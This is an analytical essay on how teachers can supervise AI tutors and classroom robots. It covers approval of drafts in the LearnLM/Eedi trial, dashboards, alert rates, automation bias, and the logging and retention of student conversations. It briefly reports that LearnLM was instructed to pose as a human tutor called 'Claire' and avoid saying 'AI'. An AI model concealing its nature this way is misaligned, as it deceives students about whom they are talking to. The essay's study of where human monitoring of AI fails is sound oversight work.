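Some failures will first appear during a lesson, however well a teacher tests her instructions, and somebody has to catch them there. The safest arrangement would be for an adult to approve every reply before the student gets it, which Oklahoma's act also requires if read literally. Google and the British education company Eedi have tried this in classrooms with an on-screen tutor.

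### What happened when teachers approved every reply

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial that ran from May to June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The students answered multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi's website. If a student in the control group got the first question of a unit wrong, the site showed her a pre-written hint. A student in the other group got a typed chat instead, and the site chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and a tutor approved, edited or rewrote each of LearnLM's drafts before the student saw it.

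LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts. The tutors approved 76.4% of them with no edits or with a change of one or two characters, which usually meant deleting an emoji. The most common reason for editing was to change the pace (44.3% of edits), often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood. One tutor described children saying, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 33.6% of edits made the facts or context clearer, and 19.5% changed the tone.

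The team reports no harmful content and only five factual errors, about 0.1% of all drafts. One draft gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, three got the question or the student's answer wrong, and one contained a word in Chinese characters. But the tutors searched for errors only in the 926 drafts they had changed, not in the 2,691 they had approved untouched, so 0.1% is a minimum. If the tutors missed as many errors as they caught, the true figure would be nearly 0.3%.

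That would still be low, but LearnLM's task was easy because the site gave it the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. A robot that takes any question on any subject has none of this help.

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) is less optimistic about the same trial, concluding that even a model with special training may need human oversight to judge what instruction a student needs. Both readings fit the figures. Most of the tutors' edits improved the teaching and very few stopped a falsehood, so the tutors acted only occasionally as a safety check. The trial was weakest at measuring falsehoods, which matter most for accountability.

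The students learned at least as much with LearnLM as with a human tutor alone. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, meaning that under the team's statistical model, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying inside them.

| Support after a wrong answer | Then got the same question right | Then got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) |
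| Human tutor | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) |
| LearnLM, with a tutor approving | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so it may have had no advantage. These results are also for an AI and a qualified teacher working together. LearnLM's hidden instructions were to pose as a tutor called Claire and not to use the word "AI". The students knew that their tutors might use AI, and a real teacher supervised every message. A supplier that removed the teacher could hardly keep the Claire persona under England's product standards.

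Newer trials have tested AI tutors without this kind of approval. *StudentBench* (2026), from Handshake AI, compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people answering questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. AI tutoring produced learning gains equivalent to those from expert human tutors, and one AI tutor did so at less than a nine-hundredth of the cost, which is too little to pay anyone to approve its messages. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 48 mathematics classes and 1,763 students. For eight weeks, some classes spent half of their weekly lessons using Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that normally replies to students directly. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports randomised trials in Britain of Medly, a tutoring platform for GCSE biology,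 chemistry and physics.

All of these trials used screens and were meant mainly to measure learning. A tutor can raise a class's average score and still tell a few students something false, so good results in such trials don't show that a tutor can be left unsupervised.

### Seven adults for one class

Suppose each of 25 students gets a 50-word reply every 45 seconds. An adult who reads 240 words a minute would need

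(25 × 50) / 240 ≈ 5.2 minutes, or about 312 seconds

to read what arrives in 45 seconds. Since 312 / 45 is about 7, the class would need seven adults, and that leaves them no time to think about a reply or rewrite it.

The LearnLM Team got almost the same number in a simulation after the trial. Six tutors supervised while six others played students and opened a new chat every minute, until the supervising tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left someone waiting for more than a minute. On average, tutors reached that point with 3.5 chats open when LearnLM wrote the drafts, and with 2.3 when writing everything themselves. At 3.5 students each, a class of 25 would again need about seven tutors. The match is partly luck, since LearnLM's messages were short and the tutors also spent time editing. Tutors stopped coping at 3.5 chats, so a comfortable number would be lower.

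Approval also lengthened the average chat from 3.9 minutes to 5.1, so a tutor with LearnLM could handle only about 16% more chats an hour than a tutor without it. That supports Matthias's point that a machine is of little use if an expert has to check everything it does.

The approving adult doesn't have to be the class teacher. Eedi's tutors worked remotely and were on call during lessons, and a supplier could employ people to do the same for a robot. The team puts the going rate for an online tutor at £35.29 an hour, so seven tutors would cost about £247 for each hour of lessons. Remote tutors also couldn't see whether the student was holding a flask.

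Waiting for a teacher's approval is more disruptive in speech than in text. In 2009 Stivers and colleagues found that speakers of ten languages typically left a gap of about a fifth of a second between one person's turn and the next. A teacher with nothing else to do needs 12.5 seconds to read a 50-word reply, which is longer than the ten-second delay that made children talk over the storytelling robot ELLA. If she alone approved replies for the whole class, each student would wait about five minutes. A student at a keyboard can look at something else for a few seconds, but a silent robot seems broken, and a boy with acid on his bench may go ahead without its answer.

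She could listen to the robots instead of reading, but that takes even longer. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 50-word reply lasts 20 seconds, and she can't skim it. Hearing every reply from 25 robots would take eleven adults. One adult would be enough if the class shared a single robot that spoke to everybody at once, but the students would then lose most of the individual help robots are supposed to provide.

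### What a dashboard shows and what it leaves out

A teacher who can't read everything the robot says can look at a display that summarizes it. In *ClassAid*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested one in a university class where 54 graduate students did programming exercises for 50 minutes with help from an on-screen AI. An instructor and two assistants watched a dashboard with a card for each student. They could open any conversation and set the AI, for one student or the whole class, to give hints, give code, choose between the two or stay silent.

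The three of them changed the setting for the whole class eight times, read the logs of 46 students, changed the setting for 22 students individually and went to help five in person. The dashboard also showed that many students were making the same mistake because the instructor had forgotten to explain a concept, and she explained it on the spot. A science teacher might discover a wrong explanation of summer in the same way if several students had picked it up from the robot and repeated it in their work.

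However, the dashboard monitored the students much more closely than the accuracy of the AI's answers. The AI sent 1,107 messages, about 22 a minute, and the system raised 15 alerts. It raised an alert when the AI had given three direct answers in a row, a student had disliked three replies, or a student had finished a task in under three minutes. None of these conditions detects a false statement. Two instructors later rated a sample of replies, and each judged between 1 and 2% of them mostly incorrect. At those rates, between 16 and 20 of the lesson's messages would have been mostly incorrect.

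Teachers can also read summaries instead of full conversations. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI, a screen-based product, with 21 teachers and more than 600 students in Washington state. Four of the paper's nine authors work for the supplier. The software summarised each student's conversation, and teachers rated more than 140 of these summaries. Half had no faults on any of five measures. About 90% were easy to understand, but only around two-thirds were fully accurate, so a clearly written summary could still mislead a teacher.

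The summaries were also poor at conveying students' frustration with the AI. If they are as poor at conveying despair, a teacher might learn that the girl in the distress case had revised three topics but not that she saw no point in anything. The software also produced reports on the whole class, and in interviews teachers said the list of common questions was the most valuable part. About half of the ratings of these reports were "completely accurate", and the rest were "partly accurate".

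A dashboard for robots would also reproduce the speech recognition software's mistakes in transcribing what the student said. The teacher couldn't watch the students at the benches while she was reading it.

### Where a teacher's attention goes

Most teachers keep watch by walking around the classroom, and an AI tutor changes what they find. Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Scaffolding Breaks*, followed 157 Korean students aged 13 and 14 who used an on-screen AI for help with writing in English. The teacher said she had more time to walk around because she no longer had to answer every simple question. But in each lesson the researchers observed, four or five of the 26 students took up most of her attention. The quieter students, who had never asked her much, now asked the AI and spoke to her even less.

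The teacher also found it harder to notice what the class was struggling with. She used to stop the class and explain when she heard the same question several times, but now many of those questions went to the AI. This would probably happen with robots too, although a teacher can overhear a spoken question as she passes, unlike a typed one.

Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, studied whom teachers visit, using records from 2022–23 of 339 American students working with MATHia, an on-screen mathematics tutor that does not rely on a language model. Teachers could press a button to record that they had helped a student, and they did so in 364 of 9,565 student sessions, or just under 4%. Teachers surely forgot to press it sometimes, so the true share is higher, but the researchers had picked classes whose teachers used the button relatively often.

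In interviews, other teachers said they tried to share their attention fairly. In the records, students who had been helped before got help in 6.8% of their sessions, and the rest in 2.6%. Students who sat idle were more likely to get a visit in the same session, but less likely to get one in the next. The teachers may have had good reasons, such as knowing who needed them most. But teachers with these habits would miss the kind of student who works quietly with a robot and believes what it tells her.

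### Ten real alerts among a hundred false ones

Alerts could direct the teacher to the conversations that matter, and they sound more reliable than they are. Suppose the robots give 10,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful. The alert system catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Then

real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 99.9

share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / 109.4 ≈ 9%

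The system makes few mistakes, yet ten out of every eleven alerts are false because harmless replies are far more common than harmful ones. If each student in a class of 25 gets a reply every 45 seconds, the class receives 10,000 replies in five hours of lessons. The system would raise 22 alerts an hour, and if each takes a minute to read and judge, the teacher would spend more than a third of her lesson time on them. She will probably start to dismiss them unread.

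A supplier could make the system less sensitive. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless replies and caught 70% of harmful ones, the teacher would get about 17 alerts in five hours, seven of them real. One teacher could manage that, but three harmful replies would go unflagged. Missing three would be tolerable for rude language but not for instructions about acid, so a supplier could reasonably set different sensitivity levels for each.

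Such alerts, like the suppliers' filters, would miss the mistake about the seasons. Even a perfect alert about acid would reach the teacher after the boy had heard the answer.

### Why people miss errors when they check

Arithmetic shows how much a teacher could read, but not whether she would notice an error. That depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

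In the experiment closest to a teacher's job, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, *AI Knows Best?*) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether examples of praise for a student were effective. On most rounds, participants saw an AI's verdict, which was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the trained tutors were also wrong in 65 to 75% of cases, depending on how the screen presented the verdict. Without an AI verdict, they were wrong on 52% of the same sort of items. The people recruited online followed the AI's mistakes even more often.

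Explanations from the AI did not help. Written ones led people to follow its wrong advice more often, and every kind slowed them down. The researchers made sure the AI's first five suggestions were right, which may have built up trust, though a supplier's demonstration to a school would presumably do the same. A human check is also limited by what the person knows, and the tutors had trouble with the hard items when they worked alone.

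Older experiments show two ways people fail when they rely on automated aids. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) reports that people using very reliable aids missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice nearly every time. A teacher who relies on alerts risks missing problems that aren't flagged, because she takes silence to mean that all is well, while a teacher who approves drafts risks accepting the robot's mistakes.

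The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Approving a draft takes one click and rewriting it takes a minute of typing, so most approval screens make a tired teacher more likely to approve a mistake.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and many of the studies that found it had paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in. A chemistry teacher reading an answer about acid would probably do better than those workers. The tutors in Google's trial changed a quarter of the drafts, so they weren't approving every draft without reading it.

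A guide who doesn't know chemistry, or a teacher covering for an absent colleague, is less able to check what the robot says. People who know little about a subject tend to judge by appearances. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each received a piece of written feedback and had to say whether an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model had written it. They recognised the language model's work only 36% of the time, about as often as chance, and their answers were related to the length of the feedback but not its quality. More reassuringly, when they revised their own work, they made more use of good feedback than of bad, whoever they thought had written it.

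Designers can get teachers to check more carefully. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance, although they liked the system less. For example, a robot's software might ask the teacher which liquid goes in first before it displays the robot's answer. She would catch more mistakes but check fewer replies, and she was already several adults short.

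### Training and time

Many teachers have had little preparation for this work. RAND, an American research organisation, found that about half of US school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, twice the share of a year earlier. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, fewer than half of teachers had received any AI training from their school or district. Only about one in ten had learned what to do if using AI seemed to be harming a student, which is the training needed in the distress case. In both surveys, any course counts as training, including one on writing worksheets with a chatbot.

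Time is probably the harder problem. Teachers in the Colleague AI pilot were asked to spend 5 to 10 hours a week on it for seven weeks, including meetings and lesson planning. They had volunteered and were paid, but four of the 25 who signed up withdrew at the start because they lacked the time. About a quarter of those who stayed had never used AI in their teaching, and Liu and colleagues found that teachers without that experience typically tried a feature once and reported difficulties.

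Some of those hours were spent on research and would not recur. But if a school asks a teacher to supervise a robot on top of her other work, it should expect her to do it badly, and it would be unfair to call her negligent when she does.

### Stopping a robot and putting things right

A teacher can rarely interrupt a robot fast enough to keep students from hearing a short, dangerous instruction. "Pour the water into the acid" takes about two and a half seconds to say, and a teacher two benches away can't recognise the mistake and reach a switch in that time. She can still shout to stop a student from acting on it, and she can cut off a long wrong explanation halfway through.

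To do that, the teacher needs a control that works from across the room. ClassAid's silent setting is a good model because it works for one student or the whole class. A robot's version would have to cut off the loudspeaker as well as the language model, since the software may already have prepared the next few seconds of speech. A large button on the robot would also let a student or technician stop it. None of this helps if the robot is out of the teacher's reach, as Pepper was when small groups in Germany talked to it in a separate room.

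Stopping the robot is easier than correcting what it said. The teacher has to tell the student plainly what was wrong and what is right, and find out who else heard it. The false statement also stays in the text that the language model works from and may affect its next answer. Unless the software lets her delete the statement or add a correction, she should start a new conversation. She should also tell the supplier, because robots in other schools may be giving the same answer.

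A teacher who hears about the mistake a day later can still do most of this. That is enough in the seasons case, where five minutes at the start of the next lesson would correct the mistake for everyone, but it would be too late to help the boy with the burn.

### Who answers at eleven at night

A school in England staffed for seven hours a day, 190 days a year, has staff present for about 15% of the hours in a year. A robot usually stays in the building, but students may be able to use its on-screen version elsewhere. Salamanca's students were supposed to use Sally's avatar for homework. Colleague AI's tutor is also meant for use after class, and it saves a record for the teacher to review.

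Teachers cannot be expected to watch such conversations live. Jin and colleagues counted 953 homework sessions in the MATHia records, and teachers logged a visit in two of them, probably by pressing the button late. Google and Eedi had tutors on call only during lessons.

Most mistakes can wait until morning without harm, but a delay might harm the girl in the distress case. The tutor could notify the safeguarding lead, as England's standards expect, but the lead is likely to be asleep at eleven at night. The school could simply switch the tutor off in the evening, but that is when many students do their homework. It could pay for a service whose staff read alerts around the clock, which some American companies already offer for students' school accounts. Or the tutor could put the student in touch with a crisis line and alert a parent, though a parent is sometimes the reason for the distress.

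The school has to make this choice before it offers the tutor for homework, and tell families which hours someone will be monitoring the tutor. A teacher should not have to explain why she didn't answer an alert sent at midnight.

### What one teacher can sustain

A teacher can listen to one robot, but she can't listen to or approve 25 conversations at once. She can keep robots away from the acid, or stand beside the only one in use. She can also deal with three or four alerts an hour, if most are worth her attention, and glance at a list of the class's common questions.

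She can also read a sample afterwards. Fifty replies chosen at random take about ten minutes. If 2% of the robot's replies are wrong, the chance that her sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

so within a few lessons she will almost certainly have come across the problem, provided she recognises it. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is only about 5%. She would have to read fifty replies after each of twenty lessons to raise it to 63%, and by then robots answering 2,000 times a lesson would have given about 40 dangerous replies. Sampling therefore suits common mistakes like the one about the seasons. For rare and dangerous ones, schools have to rely on the supplier's testing and on where they allow the robot to be used.

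Nobody seems to have measured how many of an AI tutor's false statements a teacher catches in an ordinary lesson. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (Etchie and Taiwo, 2026) proposes two trial designs that could be used to measure this. It proposes them for testing a school AI system with dashboards and logs, but its aim is to measure learning, and it has no results yet. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole classes to each arrangement, which suits this question because students in a class share one teacher's attention. In a stepped-wedge trial, every class eventually gets the new arrangement, in random order, so schools that dislike being left out may prefer this design.

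Some classes would have a teacher with no special tools, some a teacher with a dashboard and alerts, and some a second adult who only monitored the robot. With parents' consent, the researchers would have the robots make a few false but harmless statements, and would correct them all before the students went home. They would record how many of these statements an adult caught, how quickly, and how much lesson time the checking took. Actors should play the students in any test involving dangerous advice.

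The trial need not be large. Suppose teachers caught 20% of planted errors without a dashboard and 40% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

errors in each group if every error were independent. Errors in the same class are not, since an alert teacher will catch several. With *m* errors in each class and a correlation of ρ between them, the number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten errors a class and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, which brings the total to about 149 errors, or 15 classes in each group.

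If teachers with a dashboard caught most of the errors before the end of the lesson, a law that makes them supervise the robot would require something they can do. If they caught only one in five, the same law would mainly create a moral crumple zone. The classes with a second adult would show whether a school could solve the problem by paying for more supervision, and roughly how much that would cost.

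## What record is kept of the robot's words and who may read it

If no adult catches a false answer during the lesson, someone can find it later only if the software has kept a copy. Without a copy, the supplier can't work out why the robot told a student to mix acid and water in the wrong order, and the student's parents can't show that it did. But a copy would also contain whatever the students said. In a survey reported in *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), 42% of American high-school students said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support, and 23% of teachers said their school had suffered a large data breach in the past year, though not necessarily one involving AI.

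### Two opposite rules

England's Department for Education expects an AI tutor to log both the student's prompts and the replies. The school has to enter its safeguarding lead's contact details during set-up, and the supplier has to confirm them before activating the product. High-risk alerts go to the safeguarding lead "within an agreed timescale", but the department does not specify how long that should be. Teachers receive reports on how long each student used the tutor and how personal the conversations became, but not on what was said. Suppliers should store only what is needed for monitoring and safeguarding and let only authorised staff see it, but the department sets no retention period.

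By contrast, the New York State Assembly's bill A11662, which would restrict robots and AI in teaching, would also forbid keeping students' prompts, conversations or audio recordings after an "instructional session" ends, with no exception for an accident, a complaint or a child in danger. The bill doesn't define a session, but most people would take it to mean a lesson. It would also bar AI systems from collecting or using "emotion inference data", whereas England expects products to detect "negative emotional cues". Under the bill, an alert based on how the girl in the distress case seemed to feel might therefore be unlawful even while she was still talking.

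Suppose that a week after the girl's conversation with the robot, her friend tells the school that the girl is in trouble, and the girl won't discuss it.

| What an investigator wants to know | Under England's standards | Under A11662 |
|---|---|---|
| What she said | The software's transcript, if the supplier has not yet deleted it | Only what she or a witness remembers |
| What the robot replied | The logged reply | Only what she or a witness remembers |
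| Whether the robot raised an alert | Yes, and probably when and to whom | Perhaps, if an adult received a message that did not contain her words |
| Whether she had said such things before | Reports on worrying patterns | Nothing from the system |
| Which model and instructions the robot was using | The supplier's own version records | The same, since the bill does not cover them |

The bill would protect the girl in some ways, because nobody could leak her words or bring them up at a disciplinary meeting. But it would also protect the supplier, because nobody could prove that its robot had praised her and asked the next question.

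### What a microphone adds

Unlike a typed log, which is an exact copy of both sides of a conversation, a robot's log contains only the speech recognition software's guess at what the student said. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues tested nine models on Dutch children. The best got 5.5% of words wrong in quiet recordings and 70% in noisy ones. The noisy set consisted mostly of single words read aloud by children still learning to read, so the error rate should be lower in ordinary conversation. *SimClass* (2025) reports that a model adapted to classroom speech had error rates of 21% and 32% on two sets of classroom recordings.

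If each word has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, an eight-word sentence such as "I no longer see the point of anything" comes through intact with probability

(1 − *e*)⁸

which is about 66% at an error rate of 5% and 15% at 21%. Real errors cluster, so this is a rough guide. In *SimClass*, extra noise mainly made the software swap one word for another. This is worse for an investigator than a gap, because "I no longer see the point of adding" looks like an ordinary complaint about mathematics. The software can also make up words. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) found that a newer version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, invented more text than the older one.

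The record is also likely to be least reliable for some disabled students. According to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026), accuracy can fall to 50 or 60% for children with slurred or slow speech.

Lathouwers and colleagues picked out reliable transcripts by comparing the speech recognition software's output with the text the child was reading. At least 98% of the transcripts they accepted were correct, but the method accepted only 42% of the quiet recordings and 18% of the noisy ones. It wouldn't work for a robot tutor, because a free conversation has no text to compare the transcript with.

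An investigator would therefore need the transcript to know what the robot responded to, and the audio to know what the girl said. If only the transcript were available, a supplier could use it to show that its robot answered sensibly, even if the robot had misheard her question.

Audio recordings also pick up classmates who never spoke to the robot. *Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables* (2025) tested software that sorts voices in recordings from devices worn by children. The best version came close to a human listener at recognising women's voices but was far worse with other children nearby. A log could easily attribute a classmate's joke to the student talking to the robot.

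In a 2026 draft of *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools*, the UK Safer Internet Centre wants students to log in individually on shared devices so that the school knows who did what. That is simple on a laptop but awkward with a robot that four students are talking to at once. Recognising each student by voice would help, but A11662 would ban voiceprints.

### What "no recording" can mean

Any robot that listens has to capture sound. Some makers promise that their robots record nothing, but that promise can only be about what happens to the sound afterwards. Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, was more candid. Its March 2024 privacy policy said the version for professionals would stop working if parents refused consent, because it relied on processing audio and video.

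In the Salamanca dispute, Realbotix backed the district's no-recording promise and told TechSpot that the system would not store or transmit identifiable student information to the company. That does not rule out the district keeping a written transcript on its own equipment. Marcelo reports that the district said all of the robot's information would be stored locally. Local storage makes a leak from the supplier less likely, but it may leave the only copy with a school that has its own conduct to defend.

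A school should ask whether the audio is kept after transcription, whether the text is kept after the lesson, and who can delete either. It can test the answer by asking the robot the next day what a student told it.

### How long to keep it, who may read it and whom to tell

Data protection law in the UK and the EU lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, with no set number of days. Students must be told, in language they can understand, how long that is or how the organisation will decide. The school usually decides the purpose and so carries the main legal responsibility, while the supplier handles the data on the school's instructions. The Department for Education cites the UK data regulator's code for children's services, which says that children should be clearly told if someone is monitoring them.

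A student can ask for a copy of her data, and the school normally has a month to reply. The right is hers, but a parent can often use it for a younger child. The school may have to remove other people's information first, which is harder when a recording is full of classmates' voices. She can also ask the school to delete her data, but it can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. In England an injured child can usually sue until the age of 21, so the fourteen-year-old with the burn has up to seven years. If the software deletes its log after a month, he can't use it unless somebody saves it when the accident happens. The EU AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, but this won't help him because the rule covers only high-risk systems.

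In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents inspect their child's education records within 45 days of asking. The right passes to the student at 18. Schools must tell families about these rights every year. They may share records with staff and contractors who have a legitimate educational reason to see them, and with others in a health or safety emergency. A conversation stored under a student's name would probably count as an education record. FERPA does not require schools to keep records, but they may not destroy one that a parent has asked to see.

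The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers companies that collect data online from children under 13. They generally need a parent's consent, which schools have often given on parents' behalf for educational products. Under amended rules that took full effect for companies by April 2026, companies may not keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written retention policy. The rules also let a company record a child's voice without consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately. This exception protects privacy, but it encourages suppliers to delete the recordings that would show whether a robot had misheard.

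New York also requires binding contracts with companies that handle student data, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY school halts AI robot purchase over privacy fears*. Such a contract could specify when the supplier deletes each kind of record and who may ask for it before then.

### Whether students hold back when someone is watching

In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, about half of students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because someone might be monitoring them. Education Week (2022) reports that about 80% were more careful about what they searched for. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) describes an earlier survey by the same group, in which 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices and 16% on students' own devices, so students who can't afford their own device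 are watched more.

These surveys concerned general monitoring software, not AI tutors, and the group that ran them campaigns for privacy. Students were also reporting on their own behaviour, and schools may be glad to discourage some of the searches they avoided. Still, if the girl in the distress case thinks her teacher will read everything, she may say nothing to the robot, which would leave an alert system with nothing to detect.

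Students may have good reason to be careful about what they write. The Independent reports that, according to records released by schools in Vancouver, Washington, at least six students were potentially outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using the monitoring service Gaggle after an alert about self-harm reportedly led to a student being outed to their family. Companies that sell such services say, based on internal data, that their alerts have saved thousands of lives. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) found researchers sceptical. The companies could let outsiders check the claim.

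Students object to some kinds of record more than others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 Chinese secondary students what an AI mathematics tutor could use to help them. About 75% would let it use their problem-solving steps and 73% their common mistakes, but only 35% would let it use signs of whether they were paying attention. The question was about what the tutor could use, not what a teacher could read. A robot with a camera could collect the attention data that students least want to share, and a supplier could avoid much of the objection by leaving the camera out.

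None of this shows how monitoring changes what students ask a robot. A school could find out by letting teachers read the robot's transcripts in some classes but not others, telling each class whether its teachers can read them, and comparing the questions students ask.

### Summaries in place of transcripts

Riahi and colleagues found that teachers wanted flags and short summaries, with the option to read a conversation when something looked wrong. One teacher warned that parents might not want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times".

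Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, built a dashboard for university programming courses that shows the instructor a report on a student's conversation with an AI tutor, but not the conversation itself. They first held design sessions with four instructors and two students, who worried about surveillance, the time it takes to read logs, and how to tell productive use of AI from over-reliance. The AI tutors the student on a screen, and a filter removes sensitive information before the software stores the conversation. After the session, a second AI writes the report, which sorts the student's prompts into planning, monitoring progress and improving a solution, gives a short summary, and lists possible risks, such as copying answers.

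Six instructors and eight students tried the prototype in a three-hour workshop, using 230 real sessions from a class of 22, with the names replaced. The instructors rated it 4.67 out of 5 for saving work, 4.50 for usefulness, 4.17 for privacy and 4.00 for trustworthiness. Students rated their comfort with what it shared at 4.25. One student said they would not want to share the conversation itself "or how many questions I asked", and another wanted immature ideas and wrong guesses to stay private.

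These ratings suggest that people would accept such a dashboard, but they are little evidence that it is accurate, because the instructors couldn't compare the summaries with the conversations. In the Colleague AI pilot, such summaries were often not fully accurate. Some instructors in Ma and colleagues' study wanted to be able to open the details for students at risk, and one suggested letting students decide how much to show.

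The dashboard would also do little to hold a robot accountable. Like ClassAid's alerts, its risk signals are about the student, so a teacher might learn that the girl in the seasons case had asked for a direct answer without learning that the answer was false. In the distress case, the one sentence an investigator needs is sensitive, so the filter might delete it.

### Keeping less or locking it away

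Schools don't have to choose between keeping everything and keeping nothing.

| Design | Cost in accountability | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete conversations after 30 days | A late complaint finds no record | Until then, staff with access can read everything |
| Seal the log and open it only after an incident | Nobody finds a mistake that no one has reported | Full conversations still exist, and could leak or be opened too readily |
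| Show teachers summaries by default | A summary can leave out or misstate what the robot said | Teachers still learn about students' habits, and the system may keep the conversations too |

A short retention period greatly reduces what a breach can expose. If a school's robots give 500 replies a day, a 30-day log holds about 10,500 of them, compared with 95,000 for a school year. Thirty days would be long enough for the investigator in the distress case, and for the burned boy if staff saved the log straight away. The girl in the seasons case might not get her test back before the log was deleted.

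A sealed log resembles an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for such a recorder. The robot sends it time-stamped data, and when its memory is full it overwrites the oldest records. The recorder must hold the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot, which would help the girl's parents reach that person. But the fields for what the user said, what the robot replied and the audio are all optional, so a robot tutor could meet the draft standard without keeping any record of what it told a student.

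Overwriting old records could also be a problem. Winfield and colleagues suggest recording movements and short-range sensor readings about every two seconds. A robot that runs for six hours a day would produce 54,000 records in a five-day school week. A recorder with room for only 50,000 would have lost the girl's conversation by the time the investigator asked for it. A supplier could avoid this by storing speech separately from movements.

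The draft also uses a simple checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but wouldn't stop someone from altering a record and recalculating the checksum. A log that might be used against a school or supplier needs encryption and a digital signature that neither can forge.

The three designs would probably work better together. The teacher would get a list of topics and common mistakes, and the safeguarding lead would get only the passage that triggered an alert. The software would seal the rest and delete it after 30 days unless a student, parent or member of staff asked for it to be saved. Teachers could also check a small sample of the robot's replies, with names removed, to catch mistakes nobody had reported. Opening a sealed conversation should take two people, one of them from outside the school, because the school's decisions may be part of what went wrong. The software should record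 each time they open one, and the school should normally tell the student.
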